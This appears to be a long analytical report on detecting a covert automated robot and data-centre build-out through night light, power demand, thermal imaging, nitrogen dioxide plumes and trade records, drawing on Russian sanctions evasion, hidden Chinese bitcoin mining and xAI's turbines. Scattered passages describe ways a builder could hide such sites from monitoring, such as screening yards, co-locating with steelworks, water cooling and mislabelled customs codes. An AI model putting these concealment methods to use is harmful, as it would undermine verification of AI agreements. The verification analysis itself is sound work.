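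Martinez still found the gap after adjusting for several differences between countries, which makes it less likely that autocracies simply have kinds of economy that produce more output for the same light. The gap was also wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer checks, which a difference in industry alone would not easily explain. In an interview with the university's Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said the inflated figures are concentrated in public investment and government consumption. Governments mostly leave trade figures alone because outsiders can check them.

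A covert builder would leave real production out of the statistics, whereas Martinez studied statistics that include invented production. The sign would be light at night growing faster than reported output can explain, although installing new street lamps could produce the same pattern.

Russia's war economy is a useful test because its arms factories have expanded quickly while its official figures have become harder to trust. *Russia's economy is much worse than it seems* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sweden's government used night light to estimate that Russian GDP shrank by 8% between 2020 and 2024, while official figures show a rise of about 13%. The Swedish foreign minister acknowledged that not everyone agrees with her government's assessment. Martinez's average exaggeration of 35% would explain only a small part of the gap, since removing it from 13% still leaves growth of nearly 10%.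 So either Russia exaggerates far more than a typical autocracy or light fell for reasons that have little to do with output.

In *The economies of Russia and Ukraine in the war* (2025), Hande, Patnaik and colleagues at XKDR Forum, a research group in Mumbai, found that total light in Russia was roughly unchanged from 2022 to 2025, with a low point in 2023. They took this as a sign that the civilian economy had declined, since military spending had risen over the same period. Light fell by between 10% and 59% in regions near Ukraine and grew in the east, which moved the country's centre of light 245 kilometres east between 2019 and 2025. They warn against using light as a simple substitute for GDP. Clouds, the northern lights and burning waste gas distort the readings, and the researchers had to correct for each.

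Barbakadze, Fidrmuc and colleagues (2026), in *Russia's Wartime Economy*, also found an overall slowdown after the invasion. Western and north-western regions contracted most, while the south and south-east did relatively better. The paper suggests that sanctions, new trading partners and more military production explain the shift. These causes are hard to separate using light data, because a region that handles more trade with Asia could brighten as much as one that makes more shells. Nationally, the arms buildup did not show up as growth in light, even as factories such as Yelabuga multiplied their floor space.

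Light at night can sometimes reveal changes at a single plant. Mikula and Sabatini (2026), in *The Cost of Industrial Destruction*, studied 29 Russian oil refineries, 22 of which were hit by Ukrainian weapons between June 2022 and May 2026. They compared each refinery before and after its first hit with others not yet hit or never hit, which removes changes common to all of them. Light fell by about 30% between half a kilometre and one kilometre from the refinery's centre, by 15–18% within five kilometres, and barely at 25 kilometres. They left out the innermost half-kilometre because gas flares and fires there would obscure other changes in light.

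With the same method, Mikula and Sabatini found no comparable fall around 106 other targets, including other industrial plants, and they take this as evidence that the refineries' decline was not just general wartime disruption. The strikes may have done little damage at the other plants, but the result is less encouraging for monitoring factories because an ordinary factory may also change the light around it too little to measure. The satellite data have pixels about 500 metres across, so one of Yelabuga's original halls would fill about a seventh of a pixel.

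### Factories that work in the dark

A *lights-out factory* is automated enough to run without people, and so without lighting. Turning off the indoor lights changes satellite images less than the name suggests, because most factory roofs already hide them. Satellites mainly record light from car parks, loading yards, streets and workers' homes. Yelabuga's housing for perhaps 20,000 workers would light up a patch of countryside even if every production hall were dark. An automated factory of the same size might need a few hundred technicians, who could live in an existing town.

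The usual relationship between light and output would therefore weaken. A country could add a large robot workforce without adding the shops, flats and street lamps that come with human workers, and an analyst using the old elasticity would underestimate its growth. Electricity use would be affected much less, because efficient indoor lighting takes perhaps five watts per square metre, a small part of what machinery needs. A plant that turned off its lamps would still need almost the same power lines. A site with a large power supply in a dark landscape could be a better indicator than either measurement alone, though data centres and automated mines would also fit that description.

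Some robot factories would be lit, because robots that see through ordinary cameras need light, as do outdoor construction sites at night. People couldn't see the light from near-infrared lamps, but the sensor used in the refinery study detects some of it. A builder trying to avoid satellite detection would have to screen the yards or keep the robots indoors after sunset.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

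In 2021 China banned bitcoin mining, in which specialised computers compete to find numbers that validate the next block of transactions. Mining uses a great deal of electricity, and anyone can estimate the worldwide total, so it offers an unusual test of how much load can stay hidden. The bitcoin network adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that miners find about one block every ten minutes. The difficulty and the number of blocks found therefore give the miners' combined guessing rate, measured in exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second.

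Locating miners is harder. Most join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards, and a pool can see the internet address each miner connects from. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) used data from four pools to estimate each country's share of mining. China's estimated share fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.29% in September, about 30 exahashes per second.

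Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped and had probably used virtual private networks, which make a connection appear to come from elsewhere. The same data gave Germany 3% of world mining and Ireland 2%, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either. The miners had probably later grown confident enough to use Chinese networks. Distant servers slow a miner's connection and cost money, so miners have a reason to choose nearby ones when they feel safe.

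By late 2025 China's share of global Bitcoin hashrate was 14.1%, or about 145 exahashes per second, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). Hashrate Index combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the software they run (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). CryptoQuant, another analytics firm, put the share at 15–20% (LexisNexis, 2025). ForkLog (2026) gives 12% for the second quarter of 2026.

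Observers can easily misread even a load as well measured as Bitcoin mining. In December 2025, an industry executive announced that about 100 exahashes per second had gone offline in a day and that China had shut down at least 400,000 machines. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, reported that several industry sources had confirmed the claim. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) later put the effect at about 20 exahashes per second. The supposed fall was about 8% of the world total. Miners find about 144 blocks a day, and chance alone changes that number by about 8%, so a one-day estimate often moves that much when nothing has happened.

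Harper's figures imply 13 megawatts per exahash. At that ratio, China's 145 exahashes would need about 1.9 gigawatts, and more if many of the machines are old. Mining on this scale had continued more than four years into a national ban, although the authorities can read every meter on the grid. According to the Cambridge researchers, miners used off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. Later they also used a surplus of cheap power in some provinces, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). Some officials may also have ignored the mining, as Forkast reported that China's anti-corruption agency has warned of public servants mining with state resources. The ban is therefore a weaker test of concealment than a determined search would be.

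Analysts know the size of China's hidden mining industry only because every miner has to send its results to a worldwide network. Foreign observers would not have this kind of evidence for a robot factory, which would not need to report to such a network. A load of 1.9 gigawatts is less than 0.2% of Chinese electricity consumption, so nobody would notice it from national statistics alone.

### Power in the reference case

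The reference case's electricity demand rests on three rough assumptions. First, each humanoid draws half a kilowatt around the clock, which is equivalent to emptying a two-kilowatt-hour battery every four hours and recharging or swapping it without delay. Second, the robot factories use 100 watts per square metre and need 3.8 square metres for each robot they make per year, the larger of the two ratios derived from Yelabuga. Third, any new workplaces have ten square metres per robot and use as much power per square metre as the factories. The programme has made 3.1 million robots by the end of year five.

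| Load | End of year 1 | End of year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Robot factories | 38 MW | 610 MW |
| Robots | 50 MW | 1,550 MW |
| Subtotal | about 190 MW | about 2,300 MW |
| New workplaces, if all are built from scratch | 100 MW | 3,100 MW |
| Total | about 290 MW | about 5,400 MW |

These figures could be wrong by a factor of two or three, partly because foundries and heavy presses would use much more than 100 watts per square metre. The workplaces also overlap with the robot factories, since many of the robots would be making other robots. The data centre figure is the oddest because it stays at 100 megawatts, which provides a kilowatt of computing per robot in year one but only 32 watts in year five. If the data centre grew with the fleet, it would need 3,100 megawatts by year five.

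Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a modern smelter that produces half a million tonnes a year draws about 800 megawatts. The whole programme would need between a quarter and a little more than a third of that in its first year, and as much power as three to seven such smelters in its fifth.

China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The programme would use about 0.02% of this in year one and 0.2–0.5% in year five. China's demand has recently grown by about 500 terawatt-hours a year, and the programme's growth in year five would be only 2–5% of that. Even without new workplaces, the programme would by then use slightly more electricity than China's hidden bitcoin mines are estimated to use.

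Individual sites would be easier to detect than the programme's total electricity use. In year one, the data centre would be the largest single load and would need at least one or two high-voltage lines. In year five, if the programme divided the other 2,200 megawatts among 50-megawatt plants, it would need more than 40 plants, each with a substation. Any one of them could pass for an ordinary factory, but a plant is much harder to move than a cryptocurrency miner's container of computers.

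Portugal, by comparison, uses about 50 terawatt-hours a year. The programme would add 3–5% to that demand in the first year and, with all its workplaces, nearly double it by the fifth. No company could connect that much load without the grid operator's knowledge, so in a country of that size the programme would need either the state's help or its own power stations.

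## Heat and exhaust gases

Almost all the electricity in the reference case would end up as heat, which the builder would have to get rid of even if the power cables were buried. Some satellites can measure roof temperature, and others can measure exhaust gases from furnaces and turbines. Both kinds of measurement can show whether a plant is running, which photographs of its buildings often cannot. They work well for steelworks and gas turbines but rather badly for robot assembly plants.

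### How satellites measure heat

A computer chip turns all its electricity into heat. A robot arm that lifts a part and sets it down loses the energy of the lift as heat in its gears, motors and brakes. Energy avoids becoming heat in the factory only if it leaves with the product, for example in a charged battery. If each of the 100,000 robots made in the reference case's first year left the factory with two kilowatt-hours in its battery, they would carry away an average of 23 kilowatts over the year, compared with 38 megawatts of heat from the factories.

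Every surface radiates infrared light, and the amount rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A perfect emitter radiates about 420 watts per square metre at 20 °C and about 700,000 at 1,600 °C, roughly the temperature of a blast furnace. The peak wavelength gets shorter as temperature rises, from about 10 micrometres for a roof to about 1.5 for a furnace, so the best sensor for one is a poor choice for the other. An analyst can work out a hot object's temperature, size and heat output by measuring several wavelengths at once, as Elvidge (2025) explains for night-time images of gas flares and steel mills.

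Real surfaces radiate less heat than a perfect emitter at the same temperature, and bare metal radiates much less. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* reproduces thermal test images, taken from a light aircraft over the docks at Birkenhead in England, in which some buildings look very cold, probably because they have metal roofs. A warm factory with a shiny steel roof could therefore look colder in a thermal image than the field beside it.

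The American Landsat satellites provide free thermal images with pixels 100 metres across. Each of the two now flying passes over a given spot every 16 days, so one or the other passes every eight, according to *Radiometric Performance of the Landsat Thermal Infrared Sensor Instruments* by Barsi, Montanaro and colleagues. According to NASA, the satellites' sensors use two infrared bands, which lets analysts separate the temperature of the ground from that of the air above it.

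SatVu, a British company, sells much sharper thermal images than Landsat's. Its HotSat-2 satellite has a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night and entered commercial service in June 2026, SatNews (2026) reported. HotSat-2 measures shorter infrared wavelengths than Landsat, between about 3.7 and 5 micrometres, so correcting for water vapour and obtaining exact temperatures is harder. Its images are therefore most useful for comparing parts of a site.

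### Ten megawatts under one roof

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, estimates that a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. That is 5,000 watts per square metre, about five times the strength of noon sunlight on a clear summer day.

An ordinary roof could not shed this much heat. In a light wind, a surface loses very roughly 20 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the air, so this roof would have to be 250 °C hotter than its surroundings. The operator has to pump the heat out through chillers or cooling towers instead, which are visible to an infrared camera. The warm air leaving them barely shows, because thermal sensors use wavelengths at which air is nearly transparent.

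A robot factory using 100 watts per square metre, as in the reference case, would spread the same 10 megawatts over 100,000 square metres. Its heat output per square metre would be a tenth of noon sunlight. If all the heat left through the roof, the roof would be 5 °C warmer than the air. But much of it would leave through fans and loading doors, and if only a tenth passed through the roof, the difference would be 0.5 °C.

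Landsat 9's sensor has noise of less than a tenth of a degree, so it could in principle detect a difference of half a degree. But at midday a dark roof can be several degrees warmer than a lighter one beside it, so an analyst would do better to compare night images of the same roof from before and after the machines start. Pixel size matters more for the data centre, which fills a fifth of a Landsat pixel, than for the factory, which covers ten. Five degrees of warming across the data centre's roof would look like one degree in a Landsat image, while HotSat-2 would divide the same roof into about 160 pixels.

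### Which parts of the chain run hot

Steelmaking is by far the easiest stage to detect. A square metre of exposed metal at 1,600 °C radiates about as much heat as 1,700 square metres of roof at 20 °C, so a small opening can stand out in a fairly coarse image.

Robot assembly consists mostly of fastening, wiring and testing, all at room temperature, but making some of the parts requires heat. Foundries melt aluminium for casings at around 700 °C, gear makers harden steel teeth at about 900 °C, and magnet makers bake pressed powder at more than 1,000 °C. These furnaces are fairly small, usually stand indoors and look much like those of a car-parts supplier.

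Data centres give off a great deal of heat at low temperatures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that infrared satellites could identify the ones in use because their temperature may stay within a narrow range all day. An automated factory might be similarly steady, whereas a plant that sends its workers home would be cooler at night and on Sundays. A steady temperature would not be enough to identify an automated factory, though, because a cold store or a car plant working three shifts would have one too.

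### Heat as evidence that a plant is running

In January 2026 SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company said the image distinguished active chillers, transformers and electrical yards from dormant ones (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), aimed at investors, claims that such images often reveal a data centre's start date days or weeks before its owner announces it.

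These claims come from the vendor, SatVu, which published no records from the mine's operator to compare with the image. The company's first satellite had failed in December 2023, and HotSat-2 did not launch until March 2026, so the picture was probably more than two years old. SatVu also promised monitoring "regardless of weather", although clouds block infrared light.

HotSat-2 has since provided a better example. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the satellite photographed the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Santiago de Cuba on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude. Outsiders could check the image against the date of the announcement. But a refinery heats crude oil in large furnaces, so its heat is much easier to detect than a robot factory's. SatVu also said that the Gorgon gas plant in Australia was running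 at 50% of capacity, but did not explain how it had turned heat into a percentage.

Images taken from an aircraft provided clearer evidence in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, had installed gas turbines to power its Colossus 1 data centre. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental legal group, had the site photographed on 9 April 2025 and counted 35 turbines, according to its *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. xAI had applied for a permit for 15. Days later, the city's mayor said that only 15 of the 35 were running. Thermal images from a second flight on 24 April showed more than 30 in operation, and DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) gives the count as 33.

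Ordinary photographs had shown how many turbines there were, but only thermal ones showed how many were running. A turbine stays hot for a while after it shuts down, but this is very unlikely to explain 18 extra hot machines at the same moment. DroneXL (2026) reported that thermal imagery later showed at least 15 turbines running at xAI's next site, in Southaven, Mississippi, nearly two weeks after the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had clarified that such turbines need permits. Turbines are a favourable case for thermal imaging because they stand outdoors and their exhaust is several hundred degrees hot. The photographers could also fly close to the site, which a state hiding a weapons programme would not allow.

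### Estimating output from furnaces

Analysts have also tried to estimate production in very hot industries. d’Aspremont, Arous and colleagues (2024), in *Satellites turn “concrete”*, used daily infrared images to tell whether each of about 500 cement plants was working, and combined the results into an index. According to Bricongne, Meunier and Lietti (2023), who worked on the project, the index predicted construction activity very well compared with other indicators. The method records whether kilns are on or off, which is easier than measuring how much cement they make.

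*Combining Multi-Satellite Products for Monitoring the Steel Industry* (2026) estimated steel output from the heat visible in satellite images. It counted the hot pixels at two steelworks in northern Spain, Gijón and Avilés, in 1,246 Sentinel-2 images from 2016 to 2024, and compared each year's count with Spain's steel output. The counts usually accounted for more than 94% of the variation in output (R² above 0.94). Estimates of national output in 2024, based on data up to 2023, had errors of −8.8% to +5.7% for Spain and within about 15% for France and Germany.

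These results are less impressive than they look because the researchers forced the fitted line through zero, which can produce a high R² for any two quantities that stay fairly steady from year to year. Spanish output changed by only about 4% between 2023 and 2024, so repeating the previous year's figure would have been about as accurate. Electric furnaces at other sites also made roughly 69% of Spain's steel in 2024. The images gave more convincing evidence about individual machines, showing the coke ovens at Gijón inactive until 2019, when a known rebuilding project was ending, and a sharp fall in furnace activity during the pandemic in 2020.

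Searching for unknown steelworks is harder still. Yang, Ai and Arkolakis (2025), in *A Geospatial Approach to Measuring Economic Activity*, trained a model on air pollution, night-time light and ground temperature in about 1.4 million one-kilometre squares across China. It located about 40% of the plants not in its training data to within one kilometre and 70% to within five. It did not place the rest that closely, even though steelmaking is one of the hottest and dirtiest industries. The model estimated output better, with an R² above 0.8, and captured the drop at the Chinese New Year. But for those estimates it also used each plant's location and furnace type, which an analyst would not have for a hidden plant.

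Satellite estimates can also depend on the official figures that people might use them to check. *China daily CO2 emission estimates 2019-2025* (2026) uses satellite-based indicators of steel and cement production to divide each month's emissions among its days. The monthly totals come from production figures published by China's statistics bureau, so the estimate would miss a plant left out of those figures.

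### Nitrogen dioxide and other exhaust gases

Very hot flames combine nitrogen and oxygen from the air into nitrogen oxides. One of these, nitrogen dioxide, absorbs violet and blue light. Satellites measure how much of that light is missing from sunlight reflected by the Earth, and analysts use this to calculate how much nitrogen dioxide lies between the ground and space. The gas usually lasts only hours in the lower atmosphere, so high levels tend to be close to their source.

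Goldberg (2026) counts at least 13 active satellites that measure the gas. The European instrument TROPOMI covers nearly the whole world once a day, with pixels of 3.5 by 5.5 kilometres. According to Nawaz, instruments that stay above one region measure it hourly during daylight: TEMPO over North America, GEMS over Asia and Sentinel-4 over Europe.

The turbines at Southaven, which power xAI's larger Colossus 2 data centre, have become the main test of this method. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) averaged TEMPO's hourly measurements over two-week periods, rotating each image so that the wind always blew in the same direction. This lined up plumes too faint to detect in a single image. They subtracted the pattern measured before the turbines arrived and calculated how much gas the wind was carrying away. Tests on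 seven power plants with meters in their chimneys showed that the method underestimated emissions by a factor of 1.78, so they corrected for this.

Gauld and colleagues first detected a plume in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, plus or minus 220, though neighbours had been complaining about the noise since November. After February 2026, emissions averaged about 870 kilograms an hour, some 19 times the 47 kilograms expected under a permit for 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls. Emissions at the permitted rate would have been too low for the method to detect.

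Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, found that the rise in nitrogen dioxide at Southaven was the most anomalous among 656 US urban locations in any year since 2020. The rise grew as the company added turbines and was strongest in light winds, as expected from a nearby source. Two neighbouring power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it. Qiang and colleagues also searched the whole contiguous United States for lasting increases without specifying locations in advance. Southaven ranked first, or second behind a Colorado wildfire, in every version of the search that could rank it. An analyst with no tip could therefore have found this site, but it was a large one, with about 1,500 megawatts of turbines by May.

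The size of the emissions is much less certain. From the turbine models and their operating hours, Qiang and colleagues estimated only 216 kilograms an hour between April and July, about a quarter of the 870 kilograms that Gauld and colleagues estimated from satellite data. Qiang and colleagues' emission rate for turbines without controls was 0.46 kilograms per megawatt-hour. Dividing the satellite estimate by that rate gives an output of about 1,900 megawatts, twice the average capacity of the uncontrolled turbines then on site. Analysts can tell from exhaust gas that a large plant is burning fuel, but not yet how much power it produces.

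The gas measurements at Colossus 1 were ambiguous, although the thermal images were clear. University of Tennessee researchers working for TIME found that average nitrogen dioxide in the area had risen by 3% and peak levels near the site by 79%. University of Memphis researchers found little change in air quality in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, published in The Conversation, but their satellite comparison covered fine particles and their modelling relied on the company's emissions figures. The neighbourhood was already heavily polluted, which makes a new source harder to distinguish.

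A builder can also clean the exhaust. Selective catalytic reduction uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn about 90% of a turbine's nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Carbon dioxide is harder to remove, but a modest plume is difficult to detect because the air already contains so much of it.

*Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025) describes a method for estimating the electricity output of larger power stations from the visible plumes of water vapour above wet cooling towers and certain chimneys. Only 4% of the world's fuel-burning power plants have these structures, but those plants emit about 43% of the carbon dioxide from all fuel-burning plants. For the rest, Climate TRACE, a group that tracks emissions, assumes a national average for each fuel.

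### Clouds, water, rock and hot neighbours

Clouds block both thermal and nitrogen dioxide measurements, and nitrogen dioxide instruments also need daylight. SatVu plans to operate ten or more satellites and observe important sites up to 20 times a day, but for now a programme can run its hottest processes on cloudy days or between passes. This would be harder with a furnace, which is expensive to stop and restart.

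Water can carry heat away with little trace. A 100-megawatt data centre that released all its heat into a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second would warm the water by about a quarter of a degree. Satellites once tracked warm seawater for up to 100 kilometres from a Korean nuclear power station, but that plant had a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and released the water at the surface. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calculates that even a large data centre on the seabed would usually warm the surface by less than its temperature naturally varies.

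Rock is a poor heat sink. A 100-megawatt data centre in a tunnel would give off enough heat in a year to warm about 70 million cubic metres of rock by 20 °C. Heat spreads only a few metres through rock in that time, so the operator would need ventilation shafts or cooling water. Ground that never freezes around a shaft could then reveal the site.

The simplest way to hide a data centre's heat and exhaust may be to build it beside another hot site. A data centre next to a steelworks could share a Landsat pixel with the steelworks' hot equipment, and the turbines that power the data centre could share a nitrogen dioxide pixel with the steelworks' chimneys. A sharper thermal image would separate the two buildings, but someone would first need a reason to order one.

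### Heat in the reference case

The heat output in the reference case follows directly from its power figures. The table assumes that the data centre is as compact as the one in *How to Catch a GPU*, that all workplaces are new and that all the robots are in them.

| First-year site | Heat | Floor area | Heat per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 100 MW | 20,000 m² | 5,000 W |
| Robot factories | 38 MW | 380,000 m² | 100 W |
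| Workplaces, including robots | 150 MW | 1,000,000 m² | 150 W |

The data centre would be the easiest to detect, and a single sharp image on a clear night could probably show that it was running. If a tenth of the heat from the factories and workplaces escaped through their roofs, the roofs would be less than a degree warmer than the air, much like those of a heated warehouse in winter. Yearly doubling would not make the roofs warmer, because each new hall would be about as warm as the last. By the fifth year the programme would give off up to 5,400 megawatts, but nearly all of it would come from thousands of hectares that were only slightly warm. A data centre that grew with the fleet would be an exception, reaching 3,100 megawatts, about three times the computing load of Colossus 2 in mid-2026.

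Exhaust gas would be a weak signature in the first year. If gas turbines without pollution controls powered the data centre, they would emit 46 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour at Qiang and colleagues' rate, or 93 at the rate Gauld and colleagues inferred. The first plume detected at Southaven corresponded to about 530 kilograms an hour. In year five, supplying the whole programme with the same kind of turbines would emit 2,500 to 5,000 kilograms an hour. That would be conspicuous at one site, but if it were divided among 40 sites, each would emit only 60 to 125.

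Steelmaking is the easiest stage to detect, but it would give almost no warning because a programme could easily buy the steel it needed instead of building its own steelworks. If each robot contained 50 kilograms of steel, the first year's output would need 5,000 tonnes, which the Avilés works could make in about ten hours at full capacity.

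## Imports of machine tools and robot parts

A programme that buys its steel and components doesn't need to build furnaces that satellites could detect, but customs officials normally record what it imports. Sanctions on Russia have been a test of how much these records reveal about a growing arms industry. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, investigators have traced specific machine tools to specific missile plants, often a year or more after the machines arrived.

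### How customs records work

The exporter and the importer each declare a shipment's product code, quantity, weight and value, and the country it came from or is going to. Statistics offices add up the declarations by product, month and partner country, and most governments send the totals to Comtrade, a public United Nations database. The records of single shipments, which also name the buyer and seller, are usually confidential. Investigators get them through leaks or from companies that sell trade data.

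Product codes come from the Harmonized System, whose first six digits mean the same thing almost everywhere. Code 8457 10 covers machining centres for working metal, which are computer-controlled (CNC) machines that mill, drill and bore a part with a succession of tools. The code doesn't distinguish a basic machine for pump housings from a five-axis one, which can tilt the tool or the part to cut the curved surfaces of a missile's fins.

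The declared origin is the country where a manufacturer made the goods or last changed them substantially. United24 Media's *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* reports that Chinese factories buy German and Japanese control systems and build them into their own machines, which then count as Chinese. The declared destination is only the exporter's statement of where the goods are going.

### Mirror statistics

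Analysts can compare the exports one country reports with the imports its partner reports. This comparison, called *mirror statistics*, is most useful against a secretive importer, which can falsify its own figures but not those of its suppliers.

If country A reports exporting $100 million of machining centres to country B, B should report importing perhaps $106 million, because importers usually include freight and insurance and exporters usually leave them out. If B reports only $60 million, $46 million is missing. B may be hiding the machines, or they may have gone to a third country. Some may also have left in December and arrived in January, or entered B under a different customs code. *Dynamics of discrepancies in Russian foreign trade statistics* (Rodichev and Zinyakov, 2026) lists trade costs and changes in transport routes among the causes of such gaps, alongside manipulated customs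 and tax reports. An analyst therefore needs to know the usual size of a gap before drawing much from it.

China reported $27.2 billion of exports to Kyrgyzstan, which belongs to a customs union with Russia, in 2025, while Kyrgyzstan recorded about $5 billion of imports from China, according to Caspian Post's *Trade Data Gaps Between China and Central Asian States*. The gap averaged about $4 billion a year from 2018 to 2021, jumped to $11.4 billion in 2022 and kept widening. Only the increase over the 2018–2021 average, about $18 billion, is likely to have anything to do with the war in Ukraine, and much of that may be clothes and cars. Researchers quoted by Kharon, a sanctions research firm, think both countries' figures are probably wrong and the true figure is somewhere between them.

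*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compares trade records one product at a time, for example matching Austria's recorded exports of an item to Armenia against Armenia's recorded imports of it from Austria. About half of the abnormal rise in EU and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan in 2022 and 2023 never appeared in those countries' import records. Goods travelling by land from the EU to these countries can cross Russia on the way.

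Chupilkin and colleagues found that this loss in transit was 30–50% greater for product groups under EU sanctions, which careless paperwork would not explain. New routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions. When the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, the missing trade in those goods fell somewhat compared with that in other goods. But the extra exports to the three countries, including those that vanished, replaced only about a tenth of the sanctioned goods that the EU and Britain had stopped sending to Russia directly.

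Trade data eventually led the EU to ban some exports to Kyrgyzstan. EU exports of the most sensitive goods to Kyrgyzstan rose by nearly 800% between the period before the invasion and the first ten months of 2025, and Kyrgyz exports of the same goods to Russia rose by about 1,200%, according to the campaign group Freedom for Eurasia. In April 2026 the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) accused Kyrgyzstan of a "systematic and persistent failure" to stop the re-export of certain machine tools. The ban covers two codes, 8457 10 for machining centres and 8517 62 for communications equipment, according to Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026). Lathes have a different code, 8458, so the ban appears to leave out computer-controlled lathes, which Russian missile makers also buy.

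An exporter can also declare the wrong code. For example, the EU bans exports to Russia of X-ray machines for non-medical uses but not of dental ones, and the two have neighbouring codes. Chupilkin and colleagues found only weak signs of such mislabelling across all goods. However, Euromaidan Press' *Russia's arms industry still importing vital foreign CNC machines despite sanctions* reports that journalists at iStories, a Russian investigative outlet, studied customs data on machine tools and concluded that their import figures were much too low because of incomplete documents and mislabelled goods from Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan. Mislabelling could be rare overall and still matter for a few valuable machines.

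### Russia through its suppliers' records

Russia has stopped publishing its customs totals, and the unofficial records of individual shipments have been incomplete since 2023. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) therefore uses other countries' reported exports to Russia. It covers 50 types of goods that sanctioning governments consider critical to Russia's weapons, from chips to CNC machine tools. Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period, although its arms industry needed more of them.

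The countries that publish figures account for 97–98% of Russia's total imports, but figures are missing or incomplete for some of the countries most suspected of supplying critical goods. The United Arab Emirates, which publishes no figures by product, supplied about 5% of these goods in 2023. Kazakhstan's figures end in February 2024, and Thailand's end in February 2025, its highest month on record. Risinger and colleagues say their method systematically undercounts the trade, partly because China and Hong Kong seem to report less than Russian shipment records show. Pressure on third countries also gives them a reason to report less.

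Monthly figures can nevertheless expose a new route quickly. Russia bought $1–10 million a month of goods such as navigation equipment and digital cameras from India in 2023. Purchases rose to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. An American official reportedly sent Indian banks a veiled threat of sanctions in July, and by September the trade had fallen to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues credit the threat for most of this fall, though these figures can't show whether some of the goods moved to a less visible route.

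The same data contain a possible early warning. The Netherlands was Russia's main source of the most sensitive chips before the war, supplying about $20 million a month in 2021. In December 2021 that figure rose to $63 million, which Risinger and colleagues interpret as an apparent attempt to stockpile before the invasion. Trade statistics usually appear one to three months late, so an analyst could have seen this figure a few weeks before the invasion at best. Without other evidence to explain it, the increase would have looked like one unusually large month.

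Chinese supply has replaced much of the lost trade. Risinger and colleagues put China's share of the critical goods at about 75%. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with official statistics, reported that China's share of Russia's sanctioned technology imports rose from about 80% to 90% in a year (The Moscow Times, *China Now Supplies 90% of Russia's Sanctioned Tech Imports*, 2026). The two estimates probably cover different goods, and both include Western products that passed through China. Risinger and colleagues say China buys so many critical goods from sanctioning countries that the part sent on to Russia can't be detected in national totals. Golts, in *Russia's military-industrial complex* (2026), expects makers of traditional weapons to have growing problems with machine tools, which he says only China can now supply.

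### From the border to the factory

Customs totals show that machines entered a country, but an analyst looking for a hidden programme also needs to know which factory received them. The best-documented example is Votkinsk, a Russian state plant that assembles Iskander and intercontinental ballistic missiles. The Kyiv Independent's *How Russia prepares its strategic missile plant for 'eternal war'* reconstructed its expansion in mid-2025 from contracts, customs records and satellite images.

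The Russian government agreed to pay for new equipment in December 2022, and the plant signed most of the contracts in the first half of 2023. It bought through little-known Russian trading firms. In May 2023 one of them, Ural Machine Tool Company, agreed to supply $2.5 million of foreign machines, including Taiwanese-brand machining centres with Japanese controls. Russian customs records list the sender as the brand's factory in mainland China. The machining centres reached the plant in January 2024. Planet Labs images show bare ground at the site of the plant's largest new workshop in 2023 and a finished building in 2024.

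The contracts were essential because the customs records named only the trading firms, which gave little indication of where a machine ended up. An analyst at the Economic Security Council of Ukraine said that at least 190 of 210 Russian machine-tool importers had worked with defence enterprises, Kyiv Post reported. Such ties are therefore normal among these importers and don't identify a particular plant.

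Votkinsk's purchases would also have been far too small to stand out. Russia imported more than 22,000 CNC machines between January 2023 and July 2024, according to the council's study of customs data. United24 Media's *Russia Acquires a Whopping $18.2 Billion in CNC Machines Despite Sanctions* reports that they were worth $18.2 billion with parts and consumables. China's 62% share came to $2.6 billion, which implies that the machines alone were worth about $4.2 billion. The Kyiv Independent identified dozens of machines at Votkinsk worth just over $11 million, or about 0.3% of that. The plant's managers claimed 7,000 new pieces of equipment, so these machines were only part of its expansion, but even ten times as much would not have been noticeable in the national total.

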